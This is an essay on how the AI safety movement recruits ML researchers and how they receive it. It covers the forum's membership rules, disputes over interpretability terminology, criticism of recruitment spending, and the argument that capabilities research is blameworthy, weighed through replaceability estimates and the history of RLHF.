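Critics who do want to engage may not know what to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to. They have an interest here, since they run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But a professor who asks a recruiter for the definitive paper will run into the same difficulty.

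The Alignment Forum's membership rules added to the impression of a closed circle. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify, even for someone doing "really great work". The forum was likely to offer membership only after several members were excited by a person's research. Everyone else could submit work for review or post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it.

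An interpretability researcher who had co-written a long review for the Alignment Forum applied for membership three times without success. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the researcher reported that it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there. The researcher also dreaded telling colleagues that there was a great forum for AI safety, but that they had to post on a site about rationality to take part. At the time, candidates for professorships were still leaving long-term AI safety out of their job talks for fear of losing offers.

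The site's team apologised for the confusion but defended the rules. They said almost every researcher they consulted when setting up the forum had refused to join an open one, because open forums fill with poor comments. Members could also decide what appeared on the site, which made them more like editors than authors. The team pointed out that most academic discussion happens in private, while anyone could read the forum and reply through LessWrong. This is a fair defence of having standards, but the researcher's main objection was that applicants couldn't tell what the standards were.

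Researchers can also find the discussion unwelcoming. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, co-wrote a 2016 paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which models a human and a robot as partners pursuing a goal that only the human knows. He meant it as a way to state alignment problems precisely. In a Twitter exchange collected as *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, he said he had read through the "weird jargon-y literature", done careful work, and then seen people reject it as a failed solution to a problem he had never claimed to solve.

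Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts on the idea, that he had spent over 50 hours on it, and that Hadfield-Menell had never posted there to correct anyone. Habryka also blamed Russell, a co-author, for publicly promoting the idea as a solution. Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same Berkeley group, thought the typical LessWrong commenter had probably not read the paper. He added that conference reviewers often misread this line of work in the same way, so publishing in the usual places would not have prevented the misunderstanding.

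Conferences are slow, which gives safety researchers a good practical reason to avoid them. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in any other field. Other ML researchers deal with the same problem by posting preprints, papers that anyone can read before peer review. Safety researchers can do this too, although one who had turned forum posts into preprints said the posts needed significant rewriting. The need for speed therefore doesn't justify writing only for people who already know the vocabulary, though it does justify skipping conferences.

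### Complaints of reinvention

People who publish apart from a field can also miss what its researchers already know. The best-documented complaint comes from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Many of them had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, and by 2018 they had a popular workshop. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his attempts to reverse-engineer image models. This was new in computer vision. The following year his circle turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the movement entered NLP without engaging the people already pursuing similar aims.

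One of Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples is the probe, a small model trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a larger model's internal state. NLP researchers adopted probes early, then found that many seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a successful probe might reveal nothing about the larger model. They developed stricter designs and began checking whether changing the model's internal state changed its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer tools, including the sparse autoencoders popular in AI safety, have many of the same weaknesses. Newcomers could easily miss the earlier warnings because popular tutorials often covered only the literature from 2021 or 2022 onward.

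"Mechanistic" also became a sign of group membership. Strictly, it describes research that finds the causal steps between a model's input and its output. Much older NLP work fits that definition but isn't called mechanistic, while people apply the term to work from the newer community whatever its method. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the word, used this way, describes who wrote a paper rather than what they did.

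Both come from the NLP side of the dispute, but they credit the newcomers with discoveries, such as pairs of components that let a model continue a repeated pattern, and with testing causes more often. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the once scattered communities as increasingly converging under the newer name and traces their shared history to the 1980s.

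### Whether plain language keeps the claim

Recruiters can replace some technical terms with plain language and lose little meaning. "Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off" conveys most of what instrumental convergence means, and a researcher can dispute it immediately. Inner alignment is harder to paraphrase. Someone who hears only "distribution shift" may take it for a robustness problem and miss the worry about a capable system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Replacing "x-risk" with "reliability" omits the possibility of extinction, which is usually why the recruiter got in touch.

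The reading study raises the same problem. A reader pointed out that some of the better-liked items put less emphasis on existential risk, and that gentler introductions might lead people to work on less relevant topics. In his winning posts, Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and says little about catastrophe. If this difference in emphasis explains the whole ranking, researchers were objecting to the claim about existential risk, and better wording won't help much.

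Gates's talk is evidence against such a pessimistic reading. It dealt directly with alignment and catastrophic risk and still came second, perhaps because it reported Gates's earlier interviews, including other researchers' objections to the arguments. Participants knew that Gates was running the study, which may have made them kinder to the talk, though Gates noted that they criticised other items freely.

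Field's reading experiment had less encouraging results. None of the passages, which included an excerpt from the same Russell essay, shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount. Respondents who disliked what they read had understood the argument but thought it was a bad one, complaining of missing evidence and of trend lines extended too far into the future.

Another reader of Gates and Burns's results worried that the project assumed the arguments were sound and only their framing needed fixing. Gates replied that the earlier interviews had examined where researchers disagreed, but also suggested that the two groups had different goals and that a selfish person could rationally work on AI even if the risk was high. Researchers who had raised technical objections might dislike that explanation of their disagreement.

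How much a recruiter can safely leave out when using plain language depends on what they are asking for. A researcher can do useful work on interpretability or distribution shift without believing that AI might kill everyone, so a recruiter can propose such a project without mentioning that possibility. But someone deciding whether to leave a good job because of extinction risk needs to hear the claim about extinction in whatever words make it easiest to challenge.

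## How spending on recruitment was received

By 2022 many newcomers had noticed that AI safety and EA groups had far more money than other student societies, and some thought worse of the groups because of it. Most of the testimony comes from EA student groups. The ML researchers who complained publicly wrote mainly about prizes and research funding.

### What the money bought

Open Philanthropy began its own programme to pay student organisers in mid-2022. Bergal wrote in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer* that it would support groups on AI safety, EA, rationality and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy listed starting rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for a full-time undergraduate in the United States. Part-time organisers were paid in proportion to their hours, and most worked 15 hours a week or less. If full time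 means 40 hours, an undergraduate working 15 would have earned about $17,000 to $30,000 a year, which is still a lot of money for running a club.

The Washington Post article on campus AI safety groups, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, brought these sums to a wide audience in July 2023. It reported that student leaders on these fellowships could receive up to $80,000 a year personally and up to $100,000 for group expenses. Open Philanthropy's own page gave $2,000 to $40,000 as the common range for expenses, well below the maximum the Post reported. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for organisers in more than 100 universities and cities, or roughly $50,000 per university or city. Many of the groups were not mainly about AI.

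Money for expenses went to things like food, events and retreats. Stanford's AI safety group offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction, and students in reading groups got free copies of books such as *The Precipice*, which is about existential risk. The Stanford group stopped giving away *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by its author, Nick Bostrom, surfaced in January 2023. The Global Challenges Project ran three-day workshops with all expenses paid, and donors sponsored travel and shared offices. Two Stanford academics received more than $1.5 million to start an initiative that supported student research, held an annual conference and sponsored a student group.

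Some of the money meant for ML researchers looked like ordinary academic funding. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in AI and ML offered $40,000 a year plus tuition and $10,000 in research support, according to GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Prize competitions were more unusual, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study of the movement, treats them as one of four main ways the community sustains itself and spreads its ideas.

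### What generous spending can suggest

Researchers may suspect that money spent on recruitment to AI safety is meant to buy agreement. The clearest example in ML is the 2022 safety workshop at NeurIPS. In WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that the workshop advertised $100,000 in best paper awards, an amount she had not seen in any academic discipline. According to the organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, only half the money was for best papers. The other half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with existing arguments for the risk or strategies to reduce it. This arguably strengthens her objection, because although a sceptic could engage with the arguments and reject them, anyone who wanted the money had an obvious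 reason to find a connection between their work and existential risk.

Other prizes invited disagreement. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, which it wanted outsiders to scrutinise. A donor who pays for criticism is hardly paying people to agree, although the donor still chooses the subject.

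In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe described a subtler effect of money. To explain why researchers who had studied language models for years now called their work "mechanistic interpretability", the newcomers' term, they wrote, "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." In footnotes to this joke, they mentioned EA charities' millions of dollars in grants and student societies that discuss existential risk over meals. But adopting a label takes little effort, and it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI risk. Money was also only part of Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation, since they mentioned students' need for advisers and credited the newcomers with bringing energy and opportunities to the field.

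Some people also suspect that recruiters have personal interests they should disclose. A student who gets a friendly invitation to a group may not know that the sender is paid to run it. The Post reported that the wife and brother-in-law of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had co-founded Anthropic. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that people in the field generally handled such ties in good faith, but that the ties at least created the appearance of conflicts of interest. These interests don't make the arguments about AI wrong. Professors also have an interest in promoting their own subject, but students know about it and can allow for it.

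Lavish spending can suggest that a group's priorities aren't altruistic. Effective altruism is especially open to this criticism because it taught people to compare what they spend with the lives the money could save. Organisers can reply that a retreat is cheap if it leads even one person into a career that helps prevent a catastrophe. That calculation is reasonable for someone who already believes the risk is real, but it doesn't justify the spending to a newcomer who doubts it.

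Gebru told the Post that discussion of AI had been "hijacked", and she and other AI ethicists said the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such harms deserved a robust response, but that others had paid too little attention to the more theoretical risks, partly because people thought them speculative.

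### The debate over free spending

In April 2022, Rosenfeld set out the worry from inside EA in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. He remembered meetings where people shared a discomfort about expensive restaurants because the money could go to an effective charity. Now groups paid for weekly restaurant dinners to encourage discussion. He thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, and he wasn't sure that much should change.

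His first concern was how the spending looked. People asked him whether EA should have paid for his transatlantic flights to a conference, or whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective use of money. He had recently been answering such questions more often than objections to EA's ideas. Some of the questions came from committed members, and one came from a student who agreed with the ideas and might otherwise have got more involved.

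Rosenfeld worried about how the money affected people's judgement. A first-year student who reads a free book and offers to start a group can get paid for it and travel the world, which he called the best deal any student society could offer. That student has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but went along with it for the money, and had heard people ask, perhaps joking, whether to pretend to be EAs for a free trip. He suggested booking cheaper hotels, publishing estimates of what events achieve, and telling people clearly that they didn't have to agree with a funder to receive a grant.

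Some readers thought instead that frugality could deter people. One had been put off by EA's early reluctance to spend, which seemed to show that members didn't take their own calculations seriously. Another, who did some hiring, said candidates more often asked why an important job didn't pay above the market rate than why it paid so much. A third said frugality puts off people from poor families and people with dependants.

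Others asked for better evidence, since Rosenfeld was relying on a handful of conversations. A Harvard organiser supplied some from a retreat, where 18 people had rated their discomfort with the spending from 1 to 10. The average was 3.1 and the most common answer was 1. One person answered 9 but may have read the scale backwards. Nobody suggested spending less next time. The ratings suggest that most guests were fairly comfortable with the spending, but as the organiser acknowledged, everyone in the sample had accepted a free retreat. The ratings therefore don't cover people who might stay away, whom Rosenfeld was also worried about.

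### The Columbia organiser and the replies

A year later, Banerjee (2023) described in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* how generous funding had affected him. Three months after getting involved with Columbia's EA group, he took a funded trip to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met there told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Several months later, he concluded that he had been "duped". By then he was president of the group, and he later resigned.

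Banerjee blamed the retreats more than the arguments, because guests spend several days in an unfamiliar place among confident people who know more than they do, with no time to look for counterarguments. A reader who had worked on the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops said that these had deliberately used the same intensity, but only to teach people how to think, never to promote work on AI, and was disturbed to hear of organisers using it to win people over to a cause. Bowman remembered the organisation's workshops differently. The head of CEA's university groups team defended retreats as a rare chance for students to think about big questions, but agreed that people should have other communities to go back to.

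Banerjee also thought his pay was "outrageous". The money hadn't made him take the role more seriously, and most organisers he knew came from wealthy families. He expected the campus newspaper would soon publish an exposé if it learned the amount. He proposed paying only those who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

One commenter agreed that organisers' pay could be somewhat lower and was unsure about limiting it to people in need, but disputed that paying them was odd or had no effect. The commenter said that every serious club on their campus paid students or hired interns, including environmental groups and some of the larger Christian ones. They had felt guilty about time spent organising and rushed through it, but after receiving a stipend they at least doubled their hours and felt more responsible for doing the job well.

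Open Philanthropy's surveys of organisers partly support both of them. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, reported that stipends had raised organisers' motivation and hours by a substantial though not enormous amount, and that some could not have organised without them. But organisers also said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of the reaction. Rose added that paying undergraduates for part-time organising was fairly unusual in other fields, which counts against the commenter's claim about serious clubs. The organisers were describing the effects of their own pay, so their admission that it looked bad is probably more reliable than their claim that it made them work harder. Open Philanthropy stopped offering new stipends to undergraduates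 at the end of 2024.

### What FTX changed

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of three donors who, by Rosenfeld's account, had each pledged billions to EA. While he was rich, critics could call the spending wasteful and defenders could say he had plenty to give away. After his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, people asked whose money it had been, and a retreat that had seemed extravagant could now look as if FTX's customers had unknowingly paid for it.

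After the collapse, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) warning entrants that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy offered entrants a replacement contest with a smaller prize pool (*Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

When Gebru's article appeared on 30 November, the NeurIPS workshop was still advertising the Future Fund as its sponsor. She argued that billionaires' money was steering AI research towards a hypothetical apocalypse, and that some of it was funding the race to build harmful systems. Her argument didn't depend on the FTX fraud. As evidence she cited the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders committed and the $704 million that Anthropic raised in 2021, mostly from EA donors. Those sums went into building AI companies,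 so they are weak evidence of what recruiters spent, but the fraud made it easier to distrust all such money.

Prizes for researchers continued with other backers. *$250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement*, for example, describes a contest for new tests of AI safety that the non-profit Center for AI Safety opened in March 2024 with funding from Schmidt Sciences.

### Why companies hear a different complaint

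AI companies also recruit ML researchers at conferences, with stands, parties and job offers. They almost certainly spend more than AI safety groups do, though reliable totals are hard to find. They can certainly offer more money, since the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Yet researchers seldom accuse these companies of trying to convert them.

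The likely reason is that everyone at a company's party knows the company wants to hire people. A guest can take the job without accepting a new view of humanity's future, or turn it down without feeling guilty. The company also never promised to be frugal.

Researchers complain instead about control over their work. Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real and other takeaways from this year's NeurIPS* (2020) reported that academics at the conference that December were disturbed by Google making Gebru withdraw a research paper, and saw it as a sign of corporate influence over AI research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, which discouraged people from starting some projects.

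Philanthropic funders can face a similar complaint when their grants shape what people study. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The two kinds of recruiting also overlap, since some safety recruiters hope to place people at frontier AI companies.

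### Funding in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025. Recruitment is only part of this spending, and individual grants for it can be fairly small. In May 2025, for instance, two grants totalling $380,800 supported a summer research fellowship for students at the University of Chicago, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025). Coefficient Giving now also invites people to start ambitious new safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind* (2026).

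Donors also increasingly have a financial interest to declare. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of funding depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, depends on AI. A sceptical ML researcher might find it odd that people who warn about AI also profit from it, though giving the profits away to make AI safer is at least consistent with the warning.

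Some of those profits may also go to the kind of charity that critics accused EA of neglecting. In October 2026 the funder promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

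## The argument that capabilities research is morally wrong

A researcher can turn down a free retreat without much thought. It is harder to shrug off the suggestion that one's ordinary work is helping to endanger everyone alive. Recruiters seldom state the argument for this in full, and many would reject its conclusion, but it lies behind much of the moral pressure that researchers complain about. It has four premises and a conclusion:

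1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Capabilities research brings the catastrophe nearer or makes it more likely.
3. The researcher knows this, or should know it.
4. The researcher has acceptable alternatives.
5. So the researcher is to blame for carrying on.

People who hear the argument often confuse three claims: that the work is harmful, that the researcher is to blame, and that the researcher is a bad person. The chemists who developed CFC refrigerants around 1930 did great harm to the ozone layer, but they could hardly have foreseen it, since nobody worked out the chemistry until the 1970s. A manager who knew the evidence and kept selling CFCs when substitutes were available would deserve some blame, but could still be a decent person who gave in to pressure at work. If the argument about AI succeeds, it shows that researchers are to blame but not that they are bad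 people, though they may well hear it as a judgment of their character.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper about people who build AI hacking tools, distinguishes causing harm from deserving blame in much the same way. People are ordinarily to blame only if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm and had enough power to prevent it. The paper also describes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's stricter view that everyone who causally contributes to a bad outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. That standard could implicate almost anyone who has published a useful ML paper, so it is a poor guide to whom to blame.

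### Who makes the accusation, and against whom

In 2022 someone complained on the EA Forum that they often met people in EA circles who did capabilities research or sold AI products. The writer had understood that EA members thought such work was about the worst thing a person could legally do, and couldn't see why everyone chatted about it at parties as if it were normal. The writer made an exception for people who believed that safety research required some progress in capabilities. Some readers replied that capabilities jobs were the best training for safety work, or that if careful people left the companies, careless ones would replace them.

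*Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* told lab employees that they were smart enough to see through their own self-deceit, and a follow-up comment supplied a resignation email for them to copy. One reader objected that appeals like this assume that the right choice is obvious and that the listener is lying to themselves, when both are often false.

A writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave similar advice more patiently. When software engineers asked whether to join a frontier AI company, the writer always said no, arguing that none of the companies was on track to make superhuman AI safe, so helping them was likely to be one of the gravest mistakes a person could make. Calling it a mistake criticises the decision rather than the engineer's character. The writer also answered each of the usual reasons for joining.

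In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told people who hoped to influence a frontier AI company from inside that they were "deluded" and should quit. She was mainly addressing EA members who had taken such jobs to make AI safer. She argued that one more employee could not influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy, and that the company would influence the employee instead. In the comments, she added that people stop warning the public when they work at these companies, hope to be hired by them or have friends there. Elmore had also described employees as a supervillain's henchmen. One reader thought it useful for employees to be able to see themselves this way, but objected to her presenting it as the deep truth of their situation.

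Others thought the criticism had already gone too far. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* began with a joke its writer overheard at a party, in which someone accused a friend of selling out by joining a large AI safety organisation. The writer argued that outsiders can't see someone's reasons for taking a job, that unsolicited career advice is annoying, and that nobody knows which approach to safety will work. After complaints, the writer clarified that the plea covered only safety staff. Several commenters still disagreed. One said that the same reasoning would forbid criticising someone who advertised cigarettes, and that confronting FTX employees about any suspicions could have been very valuable. The commenter wanted critics to say politely that they thought someone's work was harmful, then listen to the answer.

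Nearly all these writers were addressing employees of frontier AI companies or EA members who might join one. But a professor or doctoral student doing ordinary ML research could easily come across the argument and feel accused.

### The risk, and what researchers know about it

The claim that advanced AI carries a serious risk has support among ML researchers. A 2023 survey asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Even 5% would be a terrible risk to take with everyone's lives. Some people building the technology give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario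 Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

These numbers are guesses about an event with no precedent, and researchers can honestly reject them. In Field's survey, 43% of experts agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Anyone who blames a researcher for ignoring the danger has to allow that the researcher may have considered it and disagreed.

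Many of Field's respondents also had beliefs that would make the danger seem remote. Although most thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42% said that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing ML methods could produce it. Someone who thought such AI was far away and doubted that existing methods could produce it had little reason to think that a paper on image recognition was bringing a catastrophe closer. The survey came out in February 2025, and progress since then has made both beliefs much harder to defend. A researcher who hasn't reconsidered them might deserve some criticism, but for something less serious than knowingly endangering people.

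Senior staff at frontier AI companies would find it much harder to plead ignorance. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that two Anthropic team leaders publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. In the letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they acknowledged a real risk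 that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

Someone can know the risk without having thought much about their own part in it. A commenter on the plea described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party who worked on capabilities and gave a p(doom) of 50%. When the commenter politely asked about AI safety, the developer did not seem to have thought much about it. This is a single anecdote, but if it is accurate, the developer fits the premise about knowledge better than any academic who thinks the risk is negligible.

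### How much one researcher speeds things up

The simplest argument that capabilities research is harmful is that it leaves less time to make powerful AI safe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this argument very powerful because most jobs at such companies speed up progress towards systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

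Some safety researchers have argued that faster AI progress now could be safer. If algorithms improve slowly while the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could suddenly make much more powerful systems possible. They call this unused computing power an "overhang". Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, rejects most such arguments in *What just happened?* (2026). He says people used them to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding all at once, which left almost nothing to slow progress later. His objection doesn't rule out every overhang argument, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when someone uses one to defend their own job.

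Even if faster progress is dangerous, most researchers contribute very little to it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that increases in computing power account for most advances at the frontier. Better algorithms matter most below the frontier, where they have cut the computing power needed for modest capabilities by a factor of up to 8,000. In interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on faster progress. If they are right, adding a researcher without adding chips speeds up progress by less than that person's share of the workforce would suggest.

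A few ideas also matter far more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The Transformer's inventors introduced it in 2017 in a paper mainly about machine translation, so even they could not easily have foreseen its largest effects. This complicates assigning blame, because the research that matters most may be the hardest to recognise in advance.

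Replaceability is the claim that if one person declines a job, someone else will do nearly the same work. If that is true, the person's work does less to hasten powerful AI, as is also the case when the work is far from the frontier. The amount of time by which one researcher's year of work brings powerful AI closer is a year multiplied by three fractions: the share of the field's annual progress that the researcher produces, the part of that work that reaches the frontier, and the part nobody else would have done.

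Suppose a lead engineer at a frontier AI company produces 1/500 of a year's progress, all of it at the frontier, and a doctoral student produces 1/6,000, of which 5% reaches the frontier. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Share of the work that someone else would have done | Lead engineer | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 hours | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 8.8 hours | 2.2 minutes |
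| 90% | 1.8 hours | 26 seconds |

Raising replaceability from zero to 90% cuts each person's contribution to a tenth. The difference between the two people is much larger, since on these assumptions the engineer speeds up progress 240 times as much as the student. A critic who groups them together as "capabilities researchers" ignores the biggest difference in the calculation.

Even a few minutes could matter because the stakes are so high. Suppose that losing a year of preparation would raise the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. At 50% replaceability, the engineer's year of work would then add a risk of one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The student's year would add about 330. Someone who accepts these assumptions could be appalled by even the student's figure.

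The student could reasonably reply that the assumptions are made up and the calculation leaves out the benefits. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it 2.2 minutes sooner would save about 25 lives. And if faster progress is as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it, the expected harm disappears. The calculation is useful for comparing people's influence, but nobody should quote its death toll to a student.

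### Whether replaceability is an excuse

Researchers have used replaceability to defend taking capabilities jobs as well as staying in them. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000 to the total. The adviser thought someone worried about AI risk could do more good by learning from capabilities work than harm by contributing to it. The comparison assumes that everyone at the conference is equally influential, so it applies much better to a student than to someone running a major training project. 80,000 Hours saw some merit in the argument but was wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

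80,000 Hours was less persuaded by the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talented people, so a new recruit probably helps them get more work done. 80,000 Hours added that if the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

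Others have argued that it is better for safety-minded people to stay because they are replaceable. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, expected a researcher who quit to be replaced by someone almost as able who cared much less about the danger. The commenter thought it would be better to have worried employees in place when the time came to demand a pause. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on those employees still being worried by then and willing to speak up.

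Ngo makes a more damaging objection to replaceability. When safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic told themselves that someone else would build the technology anyway, the most likely "someone else" was often another safety-minded researcher thinking the same thing. Suppose five such people are each offered a job on a risky project, and each accepts because one of the other four would otherwise take it. They may all be right, but together they have staffed the project. Ngo proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves.

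Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, sees a limit to this reasoning. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he points out that some AI developers seem determined to race ahead whatever anyone else does, so one careful company could not stop them by setting an example. He may be right about rival companies, but an individual's choice can still influence undecided colleagues and friends. Replaceability can therefore reduce someone's responsibility for speeding up AI, but rarely removes it.

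### When safety research advances capabilities

The accusation also depends on telling capabilities research from safety research, and Ngo's history of the field suggests that people often could not. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They saw it as an early step towards supervising systems more capable than themselves. RLHF also made models far more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size.

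Several researchers concerned about alignment then worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model search the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and used similar training from human feedback. ChatGPT's release brought many billions of dollars into AI, probably speeding up progress more than most projects openly focused on capabilities had.

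Ngo tells a similar story about DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who joined from OpenAI, helped persuade the company to take language models seriously and co-started work on its first large one. He later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which Ngo considers important to Gemini's development. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a direct way to work on alignment.

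People disagree about how much difference this research made. A developer of RLHF has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with simpler training on good conversations. Ngo's evidence to the contrary may overstate the benefit of RLHF because, as another researcher told him, the model may have learned the tastes of the people who judged it. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that safety researchers often did the opposite of what they said they were trying to do, and that their community was too slow to challenge them.

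His account is a problem for recruiters who blame capabilities researchers. If a recruiter had persuaded a doctoral student in 2018 to leave image recognition for RLHF, both would have seen this as a move from capabilities to safety, yet the student might have ended up accelerating AI far more than by staying. When asked in 2026 about the 2022 complaint about capabilities researchers in EA circles, Ngo said that its writer had been closer to the truth than he had, but that it would have been better to ask whether anyone could draw a clear enough line to know whom to shun.

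Some work is still clearly capabilities research, such as planning the training of a company's next and most powerful model. 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up models accelerates AI progress the most, and that fine-tuning and building applications generally accelerate it less. But RLHF is a kind of fine-tuning, and ChatGPT showed how a popular application can attract money for other AI work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this funding effect, though Ngo's history suggests that it should have given the effect more weight.

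### Alternatives, and the case for working inside

Most people who can get a research job at a frontier AI company could find a good job elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, non-profits, academic groups and companies that use AI without advancing the frontier. These jobs usually pay less, but an experienced engineer could generally afford the pay cut. A student whose funding and supervisor are tied to one project has fewer choices, and it would be harsh to blame them for not abandoning their degree.

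Declining to advance capabilities can also hurt researchers in ways that other people never see. In the comments on Ngo's essay, a researcher recalled that his group had noticed several promising ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and chose not to pursue them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and got almost no credit for holding back. Another commenter said he could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities but cared a lot more about staying alive. Both had made roughly the choice that critics ask for, but the first doubted that many people could keep making it for long while capabilities work offered more money and status.

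The hardest cases are people who join frontier AI companies to make AI safer. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs, especially in safety research and information security, are among the most useful, since employees have access to powerful models and can influence how the company handles them. Koehler (2024), announcing the updated advice, said that recent events had made the organisation more concerned about such companies but that its overall view was still "it's complicated". The article recommends avoiding most other roles unless the applicant is very confident in the company's leadership.

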